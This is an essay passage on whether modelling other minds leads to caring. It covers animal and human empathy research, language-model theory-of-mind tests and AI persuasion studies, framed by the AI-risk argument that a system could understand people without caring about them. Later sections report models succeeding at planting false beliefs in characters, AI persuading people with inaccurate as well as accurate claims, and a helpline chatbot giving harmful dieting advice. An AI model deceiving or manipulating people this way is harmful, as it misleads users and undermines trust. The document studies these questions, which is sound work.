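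These cells resemble the mirroring in Yudkowsky's story, but their purpose may not be to predict the other rat. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the shared response prepares the watching rat for the same danger. They also think much of it is learned. Rats react strongly to another's shocks only if they have felt shocks themselves, perhaps because a rat that hears itself squeak in pain learns to associate the sound with pain. If so, this mirroring may not have evolved for any special purpose, which is also what Heyes and Catmur concluded about mirror neurons for movement.

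Carrillo and colleagues are careful to call this contagion. A rat could catch another's pain without understanding that the pain belongs to the other rat, and the recordings don't show whether it would help.

### Rats that help

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, tested whether a free rat would help a cagemate shut in a small container that only the free rat could open. Scientific American's *Jailbreak Rat* describes the free rats circling the container, gnawing at it and poking their paws through the gaps. After about a week of trial and error, 23 of 30 had learned to tip the door over. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report that rats didn't open containers that were empty or held an object. When a second container held chocolate, they opened both and typically shared the chocolate.

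A different experiment tested whether rats would give up a preferred lever to spare another rat a shock. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let a rat choose between two levers that gave the same amount of food. Once the rat had shown a preference, usually for the lever that was easier to press, the researchers made that lever also shock a rat next door. Nine of 24 rats clearly shifted away from the lever, using it 25 to 80 percent less.

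In one comparison group, neither lever caused a shock, and one rat in 14 switched. In another, the neighbour got similar shocks at times unrelated to the lever, and none of the eight rats switched, so the sound of distress alone wasn't enough to make them switch. Rats whose lever did shock the neighbour seem to have learned which of their actions caused the distress. Silencing the region that Carrillo and colleagues had studied abolished the effect.

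Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues then increased the reward for the harmful lever. Rats still shifted away from it when it gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, but not when it gave three. Roughly speaking, these rats would give up one pellet to spare a neighbour a shock, but not two. A 2018 study, *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, found a similar limit. Rats held back from pressing a lever for food when it would shock another rat, but did so significantly more often when they would receive the shock themselves.

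A 2025 review, *Exploring rodent prosociality*, describes a later version by Hess and colleagues with a harder choice. One lever gave the rat pressing it food but shocked the other rat, and the other lever did nothing. Female rats tended to give more shocks than males. This weakens one argument for a maternal origin. In the 2011 experiment, all the females had freed their cagemates but only three-quarters of the males had, and in National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, de Waal suggested that maternal care might explain why female rats seem more empathic. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found no difference between the sexes. A maternal origin doesn't require females to be kinder in every situation, but the rat experiments no longer provide much evidence for it.

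### Company or relief

Some researchers doubt that the rats were helping, because a rat that opens a door may just want company. The 2011 rats kept freeing cagemates even when the two couldn't make contact afterwards, but by then opening the door might have become a habit. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, a 2020 study, found that rats that had freed a companion many times kept opening the container when it was empty.

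Habit can't fully explain why rats free trapped cagemates. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, taught rats to open a container's door before any rat was trapped inside. The rats then opened it more often and sooner when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. This shows that they were responding to the cagemate, though they may have just wanted company.

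Experiments with water separate the two motives better. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) describes one in which rats opened a door for a rat stuck in a pool but not when the pool was dry, though opening the door would have gained them a companion either way. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, discusses another for comparison, in which rats pulled a chain to let a soaked rat into a separate dry chamber even though they had no chance to meet it.

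So distress probably matters more than the desire for company, but it could be the helper's own distress. The main result of the 2016 study was that rats on an anti-anxiety drug would open a container for chocolate but not for a trapped cagemate. This is evidence against the idea that rats help because they want company. We would also expect this result if a rat helps to calm itself down, like Batson's distressed onlooker, because a rat that is already calm has no distress to relieve.

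Like Batson, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues made escape easy. In their 2019 study, they gave the free rat a dark compartment to retreat to, since rats dislike bright places. All but one of the rats with this option still learned to free their cagemate, but they took longer than rats that couldn't get away. Relief seems to be part of the motive but not all of it. It is hard to say whether the rest is concern, because a rat might also open the door out of curiosity or for company.

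### What a different order changes for AI

The 2009 story is probably wrong about where affect sharing came from. Rats share pain, and sharing it has uses that don't involve predicting anyone. It is less certain that *concern* also came before advanced mindreading. According to National Geographic, Christian Keysers, who worked on both the pain cells and the levers, thinks the impulse to avoid hurting others is at least 93 million years old, because the ancestors of rats and humans diverged then. This assumes that both species inherited the impulse from a common ancestor, but they could have evolved it separately. Experience of shocks also makes rats more reluctant to shock others, so part of what they inherited may be a readiness to learn that reluctance.

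If de Waal's order is roughly right, understanding and caring go together in humans because our ancestors were already troubled by each other's distress when they became good at reading minds. In that case, they never took the "short step" from prediction to sympathy that Yudkowsky described, and the human case gives us less reason to expect an AI that models people well to come to care about them.

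An engineer trying to build concern deliberately might not need to solve mindreading first. Little more than a squeak can move a rat to help, which agrees with what Nichols says about toddlers and with the small amount of simulation in Byrnes's circuit. But the rats' version of concern would be a poor one to copy as it stands, since most of them never clearly switched levers and two extra pellets were enough to outweigh the effect.

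Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI does not depend on how sympathy evolved. De Waal's review even mentions natural examples of mindreading used without sympathy, in some birds and mammals that seem to take another animal's perspective when hiding or looking for food. These animals may still care about their mates and young, but here they use the ability to compete for food.

A language model learns to predict people in great detail before anyone trains it to be helpful, and it never has young to feed. As far as anyone knows, evolution never added concern to an animal that already predicted others very well and felt nothing for them, so animals offer no precedent for whether training can add it to a model.

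## Do understanding and caring come apart in people?

Some people seem to understand others fairly well but feel very little for them. In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) describe psychopathy as a disorder involving a lack of empathy, shallow feelings and manipulating others for gain. The con artist on the hospital ward seems to fit this description well.

Most of the evidence comes from prisoners, whom researchers rate on a checklist with a maximum score of 40. Because callousness is one of the things the checklist rates, high scorers are expected to lack concern for others. Researchers can test whether they are also bad at working out what other people think and feel.

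In 2008 the neuroscientist James Blair argued that understanding and caring are separable. On his account, psychopathy leaves mindreading intact but weakens the emotional response to other people. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* gives this some support. Inmates tried to judge feelings from photographs of people's eyes, and their psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to how well they did (a correlation of 0.09).

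*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants, and found that people with more psychopathic traits tended to be worse at mindreading. So psychopaths don't seem to be unusually good at reading people, despite their reputation.

The emotional half of Blair's account has problems too. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* pooled results from eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and found no relationship between total psychopathy scores and emotional responsiveness (a correlation of −0.01). The total score combines coldness towards others with impulsive and antisocial behaviour, and the two may relate differently to emotion. Research in this area is also often badly reported. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become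 a Monster?* quotes reviewers who found 66 studies of empathy in people rated on the checklist, but decided not to combine them because around half of the results would have been missing or partly guesswork.

What remains of Blair's claim is that many people with very little concern can read minds reasonably well when somebody asks them to.

### Able to empathize when asked

Psychopaths may respond differently when nobody asks them to consider another person's feelings. In 2013, Meffert and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched clips of a hand being hurt, and again while the same things were done to their own hands. In most people, the two brain responses overlap. According to *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, adults with psychopathy showed no significant overlap when they simply watched the clips. When Meffert's team told them to imagine what the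 person in the clip was feeling, their overlap was similar to the comparison group's.

This looks like an ability that psychopaths have but don't use unless told to. However, a brain response isn't the same as concern. Another imaging study also had a less hopeful result. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. When the prisoners imagined someone else being injured, those who scored higher on cold and manipulative traits had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in emotion. Evidently, telling people to imagine another's pain doesn't always produce a normal response.

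In 2018, Drayton and colleagues found a similar gap in a task with no emotional content. A figure stands in a room with dots on the walls, and participants have to say how many dots they can see themselves. Most people are slower if the figure can see a different number, which suggests that they take in its point of view without meaning to. Psychopathic prisoners didn't show this effect, and it was weakest in those with the most assault charges. When they had to say how many dots *the figure* could see, they performed much like other prisoners, and their own view interfered about as much.

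Researchers dispute what the task measures. The figure may simply draw attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would. If so, the prisoners may differ in attention rather than mindreading.

If Drayton and colleagues are right, though, psychopathy is a weaker precedent for the AI that Yudkowsky described. The paperclip maximizer constantly models people because doing so is useful, yet it places no value on them. A prisoner who hurts people partly because their point of view doesn't occur to him is different. His case shows that someone can have the *ability* to model others without much concern for them, but not that someone who used that ability constantly would still lack concern.

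### Autism isn't simply a lack of empathy

Blair thought autism showed the reverse of psychopathy, with impaired mindreading and intact emotional responses. People sometimes describe autism as a lack of empathy, partly because people with either condition can appear uncaring, as Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) note in *Feeling, caring, knowing*. But someone who doesn't notice that a friend is upset may be very sorry when they find out.

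Lockwood and colleagues looked for both patterns in 110 young adults. According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Those with more autistic traits were worse at taking others' perspective but shared their feelings just as much. The participants came from the general population and rated their own traits, so the results may not apply to people with a diagnosis.

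Many people diagnosed with autism also have *alexithymia*, which is difficulty identifying one's own feelings. In 2010, Bird and colleagues found that the insula's response to another person's pain varied with alexithymia but not with autism. A study that ignored alexithymia could therefore attribute to autism a problem that only some autistic people have, and that some non-autistic people have too. The finding also fits simulation theory, since people who struggle to identify their own feelings would have trouble using them to share what others feel.

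Affect sharing in autism may still not be entirely typical. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 other men as they watched emotional faces and listened to laughter and crying. Brain areas for movement and bodily sensation responded less to almost every expression in the offenders. They also responded less in the autistic men, but the reduction was smaller and limited to some emotions.

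Most of this evidence is about affect sharing. It makes indifference a poor explanation of why autistic people can seem uncaring, but it doesn't measure how motivated they are to help. Nichols's argument that concern requires little mindreading depends on their having that motivation.

### What brain injuries separate

If an injury removes one ability and leaves another, the second can't depend entirely on the first. Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry (2009), in *Two systems for empathy*, tested 30 patients and 34 healthy people. Eleven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, which many researchers consider part of the human mirror system, and the other 11 had damage further back.

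The patients with ventromedial damage had trouble with stories in which one character is wrong about what another thinks, and said they seldom took other people's perspective. The patients with inferior frontal damage understood the stories but were worse at recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes, and scored lower on a measure of emotional empathy. Researchers call this a *double dissociation* because each injury impaired abilities that the other left intact.

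Recognizing an emotion from someone's eyes is also mindreading, so this famous result doesn't prove that understanding and caring are separate, though it is easy to read that way. The patients' problems fit the division that the evidence on simulation suggested, with one process for feelings and another for beliefs.

The measure of emotional empathy also combined two questionnaire scales. One asked about concern, such as having tender feelings for less fortunate people, and the other about personal distress, such as being frightened by tense emotional situations. The inferior frontal patients stood out only on the distress scale. The average scores for perspective-taking and concern, which could range from −14 to 14, were as follows:

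| Group | Perspective-taking | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | −2.50 | 2.88 |
| Damage further back | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| Healthy | 5.10 | 6.00 |
| Inferior frontal damage | 5.62 | 6.32 |

The groups rank in the same order on perspective-taking and concern. The differences in concern weren't quite statistically significant, and people who like to think of themselves as kind may rate themselves highly on both. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that perspective-taking and concern vary separately, though distress followed a different pattern from both.

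A larger body of evidence suggests the same thing. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* combined studies that compared brain-injured people with healthy ones. Injured people rated themselves 0.68 standard deviations lower on understanding others, which puts the average injured person below about 75 percent of healthy people. They were also 0.38 standard deviations lower on concern, but did not differ in personal distress.

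Ventromedial damage also changes how people behave. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, describe an earlier study in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game for money. Other participants gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but the ventromedial patients didn't.

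Scheffer and colleagues tested whether such patients had stopped *wanting* to empathize. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 ventromedial patients chose feelings 47 percent of the time, patients with other injuries 44 percent, and healthy people 37 percent. The ventromedial patients were therefore at least as willing as the other groups to think about a child's feelings, though the study was small and the choice required little of them. They may fail to help because they no longer understand what others feel, or the same region may be needed both to understand others' feelings and to act on them. Either way, understanding and caring are more closely connected here than the double dissociation suggests.

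### Good empathizers and good mindreaders

Brain injuries are rare and hard to interpret, so it helps to know whether the two abilities go together in healthy people. In *Are strong empathizers better mentalizers?*, Kanske, Böckler and colleagues (2016) showed 178 people short videos of speakers telling upsetting or neutral stories from their own lives. After each video, participants rated how they felt, then answered a question that required either working out what the speaker was thinking or reasoning about facts.

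Kanske and colleagues measured affect sharing by how much worse people felt after the upsetting videos. They also gave participants two more tests, one of affect sharing and one of visual perspective-taking. The correlations between the affect-sharing measures and the mindreading measures ranged from −0.12 to 0.12. At either extreme, one score accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other.

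That seems to show that people who feel a lot with others are no better at understanding them, but we should be cautious, partly because the two mindreading measures had a correlation of only 0.17 with each other. If two tests of mindreading correlate so weakly, we shouldn't expect either to correlate strongly with anything else. Kanske and colleagues also mention that Lockwood's study, which had younger participants and different tasks, found a moderate correlation between sharing feelings and perspective-taking.

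The abilities can interfere with each other in the moment. During upsetting videos, activity in the insula tended to suppress activity in the temporo-parietal junction, one of the areas that respond when people think about beliefs. This happened only in participants who were worse at answering questions about the speaker's thoughts after upsetting videos. A nurse overwhelmed by a patient's fear may therefore be slower to realize that the fear is about the medical bill.

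### Imagining how somebody feels

Batson's experiments are the best evidence that modeling someone can lead to caring about them. In the electric shock experiment, inducing more empathy kept people helping even when they could soon stop watching. In 1982, Miho Toi and Batson tried to produce empathy just by telling people what to think about. They played students an interview with Carol, who had broken both legs in a car accident and was falling behind in a course. They told some of the students to imagine how Carol felt and others to concentrate on the information.

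Some students also learned that Carol would be back in their class the following week, and others that she would be studying at home, so they would never have to see her. Among those who could avoid her, about seven in ten of the students who had imagined her feelings offered to help, compared with about a third of those who had concentrated on the information. Among those who expected to see her in class, most offered to help whichever instructions they had received.

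Both groups heard the same interview, so the difference probably came from what they did with the information, not from one group knowing more about Carol's troubles. This is evidence against the view that modeling and caring are wholly unconnected in humans, but it gives little support to the view that caring follows from knowing.

The result has other possible explanations. Students who had imagined Carol's feelings might have expected to feel guilty if they refused, and seeing less of her wouldn't relieve that guilt. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that imagining someone's feelings makes people see more of themselves in that person, so they help partly to benefit themselves. Batson disputed this. If Cialdini is right, the effect is closer to self-other overlap than to concern, and it might not extend to someone who seemed very unlike the helper.

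How people imagine another person's trouble also matters. In another 1997 study, Batson and colleagues compared imagining how a person in trouble feels with imagining how you would feel in her place. Both produced concern, but imagining yourself in her place also produced more personal distress. Simulation, as simulation theorists describe it, is much like imagining yourself in the other person's place, at least in its simplest form.

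People can relieve personal distress by staying away, which may be why most of the students who had only taken in the information about Carol didn't help if they could avoid her.

### Dulling one's own pain

If people share others' pain through the same brain processes that produce their own, a painkiller should also make them less sensitive to other people's pain. Rütgen and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a placebo, which can reduce pain when people expect it to, partly because the brain releases its own opioids. Participants for whom the placebo worked also responded less to another person's pain. When the team gave people naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, both effects disappeared.

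The placebo studies are better evidence than overlapping brain scans, but no other laboratory has yet replicated them, as Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) point out in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, though researchers have reported similar results with acetaminophen, a real painkiller. Believing they have taken a painkiller may also change how people judge others' pain.

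To remove this problem, Braunstein and colleagues gave 35 people naltrexone without telling them what it was. Naltrexone blocks opioids, so it should have made shocks hurt more and made watching someone else get them more unpleasant. Instead, both ratings fell, by 0.43 and 0.36 standard deviations. The two ratings still moved together, as they should if one's own pain and shared pain have a common mechanism, but nobody predicted that they would fall.

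Participants also rated how painful the shocks were for the other person. Those ratings fell by only 0.21 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The drug may have reduced how much participants minded the other person's pain more than it changed how much pain they thought that person felt, but the study was too small to establish this.

The most relevant question is whether people who share less of another person's pain also help less. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), participants could make a physical effort to reduce another person's pain. The 45 people with placebo pain relief put in less effort than 45 others, and they chose to help less often when helping would reduce the pain only a little. Across both groups, people who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped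 more, but the placebo didn't clearly reduce empathy this time.

So affect sharing seems to contribute to helping. But people who help because another's pain is unpleasant to them may be doing it to relieve their own distress. To tell whether they were, Hartmann and colleagues would have needed to give participants an easy way to escape the situation without helping, as Batson did. A painkiller that reduced personal distress but not concern for the other person might produce the same result.

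### From unusual brains to AI

The three abilities don't vary independently to the same degree. One person can have very different levels of mindreading and affect sharing, or of distress and concern. The evidence that mindreading and concern can vary separately is weaker, though this separation matters most for AI. Evidence for mindreading without concern comes mainly from psychopathy, with some support from Scheler's point about cruelty. Evidence for concern with little mindreading comes from toddlers who comfort people they hardly understand.

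A few clear cases of people who understand others without caring about them would be enough to support the claim that an AI *could* do the same, and some psychopaths probably qualify. They at least show that adequate mindreading doesn't guarantee caring. But nobody has measured a person with excellent mindreading and no concern at all, and the prisoners in these studies had some deficits in both.

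These people also started with human brains. The patients in the lesion studies, like those with Huntington's disease, had mostly learned about other minds while their brains were healthy, so their cases can't show that someone could learn one ability without the other. The weak correlations in healthy people have a similar limit. Small differences in eyesight may have little to do with skill among licensed drivers, even though people need sight to learn to drive. Everyone in Kanske's study had presumably grown up sharing other people's feelings to some extent, so the results don't show how well someone who had never done so would learn to read minds. An AI that learns about people from text is in that position, unlike any human patient.

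The evidence that understanding and caring are connected doesn't transfer easily to AI either. Imagining Carol's feelings made students more willing to help her, but those students could already be moved by someone's troubles. The prisoners in Decety's study also imagined another person in pain, and those with the coldest traits responded least. The effect of imagining someone's feelings seems to depend on other features of the mind doing the imagining.

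## How well language models understand other minds

In 2001 Yudkowsky could only imagine an AI that worked out what people were thinking. Language models now do this, and they learned it mostly from text. In tests up to 2026, the best models did about as well as people on many written questions about what someone believes or feels. The models were less reliable at acting on their own answers, and surprisingly bad at working out what another person can see.

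### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Many of the tests are based on the one in which Maxi's mother moves his chocolate while he is out. Psychologists call it a *false-belief test* because the right answer depends on where Maxi wrongly believes the chocolate is, not on where it is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a written version for language models. Somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model has to predict what this person believes is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, although its prompt states that the bag contains popcorn.

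If the bag is transparent but has the same label, the person can see the popcorn, so the right answer is "popcorn." Anyone who understands how beliefs work should find this version easier. A model that has only learned that stories about misleading labels end in a false belief will answer "chocolate" again.

Michal Kosinski started the argument over these tests with a 2023 preprint, which a journal published the following year. To keep the models from relying on memory, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief items. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-3.5 got 93 percent right, about the level of a nine-year-old. Under stricter controls, the newer GPT-4 did only about as well as a child of six or seven, so the choice of controls evidently mattered a lot.

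Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with small changes to the test items, such as making the bag transparent. In many of his examples, GPT-3.5 passed the original item and failed the altered one. He concluded that what was inside these models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

In 2025, Pi and colleagues argued that a model that has only read about transparent bags may not infer that a person holding one can see what is in it. When they spelled this out in the story, many of the errors disappeared. This suggests that the models could often reason about the person's belief but had not inferred what the person could see. This is a fair reply to Ullman's conclusion, but anyone who relied on such a model to predict what a person would believe would still have got the wrong prediction.

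In 2024 Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human participants on a range of established tests. It matched them on false beliefs and did better on irony and other remarks not meant literally. Critics pointed out that these tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. The same year, another team wrote a large test, ToMBench, from scratch. People scored 85.4 percent and GPT-4 about 10 points lower.

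### Good on feelings, bad on what others can see

Those models are now old, and researchers have written much broader tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task that the researchers adapted or invented. Each item is a short scene with four possible answers. The researchers asked each question five times, with the answers in a different order each time, so that a model couldn't do well by favouring one position. Llama 2 models from 2023 got between 45 and 55 percent right. The best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80 percent.

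The models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal speech, where most scores were between 80 and 95 percent. In one scene, Xiaohong should be helping her club prepare for an event, but visits a friend instead. The model has to choose how the friend feels (grateful) and how the club members feel (angry). In another task, which is closer to what the night nurse noticed on the ward, a character hides an emotion, and the model has to identify it and explain why the character is hiding it. GPT-5.1 got 96 percent of these right.

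This is notable because humans seem to recognize feelings partly by having them, as the patients with Huntington's disease suggest. Unless language models have feelings, they have learned to identify emotions well in some other way. But the comparison is limited because the items describe the situation in words, so a model can often work out the answer from what has happened to somebody, as with the maggot in the apple. CogToM doesn't test the different skill of recognizing fear in a patient's face.

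By contrast, the models did badly at working out what somebody else can see, such as how a group of objects looks from another position. The median score was about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Even GPT-5.1 scored only 62 percent at judging whether a person who hasn't seen something knows about it, a task young children can usually manage.

Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models imitate mindreading through patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. But the models were instructed to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, which could explain part of the result. Few people could rotate a scene in their heads without taking a moment. Still, seeing is one of the main ways people come to know things, so a model that loses track of what each person saw will sometimes be wrong about what they believe.

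CogToM has no human score to compare with the 80 percent. The closest measure is how often two trained annotators chose the same answer before the researchers revised the items. They agreed on every item in some tasks, but on only 72 percent of items about what one person thinks another believes and 66 percent of items about flattery. Some of the models' mistakes may therefore be on questions that people would also disagree about.

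GPT-5.1 also had an advantage, since it wrote most of the scenes from the researchers' examples. When an annotator disagreed with its answer, the researchers reconsidered the item and revised or dropped it if necessary. This may have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong, but it can't explain why Qwen3-Max did about as well.

### Answering a question and using the answer

Knowing what somebody believes is mostly useful for predicting what they will do. Li and colleagues describe a distinction between *literal* theory of mind, which is enough to answer questions about a character, and *functional* theory of mind, which means adapting to an actual partner. A model can have the first without much of the second. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that the leading models match people on many tests, but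 that small changes to the items can cause them to fail, and that they don't always act on their answers.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) tested three small models for a gap between inferring what people know and predicting what they will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4 percent of the time on questions like whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, but 28.9 percent of the time on questions like whether the shopper will pay for it or complain.

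There were only two possible answers, so the model did worse than random guessing would. It must have been making a systematic mistake, and the obvious candidate is the curse of knowledge. On this explanation, it predicted that the shopper would complain because the model itself had information about the milk, even though it had just answered that the shopper did not have it.

When the researchers reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its score on predicting behavior rose to 63.2 percent. So it could sometimes use the belief, but often didn't unless reminded. The psychopathic prisoners in Drayton's study showed a similar pattern when they counted dots.

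Other kinds of help had mixed results. Showing Llama a similar question with its answer raised its score on predicting behavior to 66 percent but lowered its score on judging whether the behavior was reasonable from 26.2 to 14 percent. Leading models are much larger than these three, and their gap may be smaller.

Methods that raise a model's scores on theory of mind tests do not necessarily make it a better assistant. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four such methods on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B in longer conversations. One method, for example, was to tell the model to consider the other person's perspective. None of the four reliably improved help with coding, editing or school subjects. The best method raised GPT-4o's score in one set of these conversations from 83.2 to 83.4.

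Emotional support improved slightly, mainly for GPT-4o. But when 100 people talked to different versions of the models, the differences were often too subtle to notice. This may be because the tests measure the wrong thing. Or tasks like helping someone with algebra may depend mostly on knowing the subject, in which case a real improvement in understanding other minds wouldn't show up in the results.

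### Playing against a mind

Games avoid some of these problems, because a player has to use what it infers and can't have memorized the opponent's next move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with several models run between August and October 2025. In one game, they played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adjusted to what the employee seemed to expect. People averaged 0.55 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 0.53, which is not a significant difference.

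The older GPT-4.1 earned only 0.37 because it almost always shirked. When it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 0.56. Here too, the model had an ability that it mostly didn't use unless required to.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, against programs that reasoned to different depths about the other player. People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better and beat the human average against every opponent. The researchers also fitted a model of the players' reasoning to their moves, and the results suggested that GPT-5 worked out how deeply its opponent was reasoning and then reasoned one level deeper.

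This is good evidence that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent, but the comparison with people wasn't quite even. In rock-paper-scissors, people had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had no time limit and were given the earlier rounds as text. The opponents were also programs following fixed rules, which are easier to predict than a person.

Cooperation requires a different kind of modeling. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, a Google team (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) told two copies of a model, each with a profession, to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one copy might be a chef and the other a gardener, and the words might be "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "Monday".

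- If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "herbs", which has something to do with both of them.
- If the chef knows about the gardener but the gardener knows nothing about the chef, both should pick "spade". The gardener has only gardening to go on, and the chef should realize this.
- If neither knows anything about the other, both should ignore their professions and pick "Monday".

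In July 2026, the team reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it had trouble unless the prompt told it to reflect on what the other player knew. In the second situation, most of the 13 smaller models picked the right word together in only 20 to 30 percent of games. When the smaller models explained their choices, they often confused their own knowledge with their partner's.

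Even Gemini's success is hard to interpret, because it was playing with a copy of itself. Simulation works best between similar minds, and Gemini could have predicted the gardener's choice by working out what it would choose in the same position. Measuring how well it coordinates with people would require human partners. The test also used only ten word lists, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written.

### Giving somebody a false belief

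*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes perhaps the most relevant of these experiments for the argument about AI risk. The experiment reversed the false-belief test by requiring the model to create a false belief in a character. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't tell them anything. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for instance, it could bring her into the kitchen while the machine was there, send her out, and then move the machine.

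Some goals were much harder, such as making one person wrong about what another person believes, or producing three sets of beliefs at once. Six models and 40 people attempted 600 of these tasks. GPT-5 succeeded at about 80 percent and was the only model to do better than the people. The tasks had the same structure whether they took place at a hotel, a military base or a wedding, but the setting affected every model's success, including GPT-5's, more than it affected people's.

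All the models produced true beliefs more easily than false ones, as did people. The likely reason is that creating a false belief requires hiding something as well as showing something. This extra difficulty doesn't suggest that a model is reluctant to deceive anyone, and it will presumably shrink as models get better at planning. Slater and colleagues call the pattern a positive sign for alignment, which seems too hopeful.

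The newest models tested in these experiments were months old by the end of 2026. Later models have generally scored higher, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

### What the tests leave out

In May 2023, an American charity for people with eating disorders withdrew a helpline chatbot called Tessa shortly after introducing it. Tessa had been giving users advice about losing weight and cutting calories that could be dangerous for them. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that good scores on social tests are often weak evidence of how a system will treat people.

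They attribute this to researchers seldom saying which part of an ability a test is meant to measure. Psychologists distinguish understanding what people believe and intend from understanding what they feel. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models are false-belief stories, which cover only the first kind, but people take a high score as evidence of social understanding in general. CogToM is better in this respect because it has separate tasks for emotions and desires.

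Tests of "empathy" have a worse version of the same problem. Many check whether a model can tell that a user is sad, or whether its reply sounds suitably sympathetic. Neither ability is the same as concern, and these tests also don't capture Batson's distinction between concern and personal distress. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues point out that a system that responded with steady compassion could get the same score as one that merely echoed the user's distress, though the second might seriously harm a desperate person.

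They propose that every test come with a short card stating the theory behind the test, the parts of the ability it covers, and what a score can't show. The card might stop a company from treating a test of emotion recognition as evidence that its chatbot is safe to put on a helpline, though it wouldn't make the test itself any better.

### Persuading people

The con artist on the hospital ward has to persuade the patient, not just answer questions about them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared several AI models with human experts at changing people's minds. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

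| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000 in prizes. Many came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still lost.

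In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while talking to an AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage over the experts seems to have come from giving people more information faster, which it could do without understanding them better. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive each group was, and the inaccurate claims worked about as well as the accurate ones.

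The human persuaders' results suggest the same thing. They said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Mindreading should help most with these methods, but they worked no better than giving information.

Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but people can be wrong about who understands them. When the researchers shortened and slowed the AI's messages in the debating experiment, people felt less understood, by about 7 points out of 100, though the change presumably didn't affect how well it understood them.

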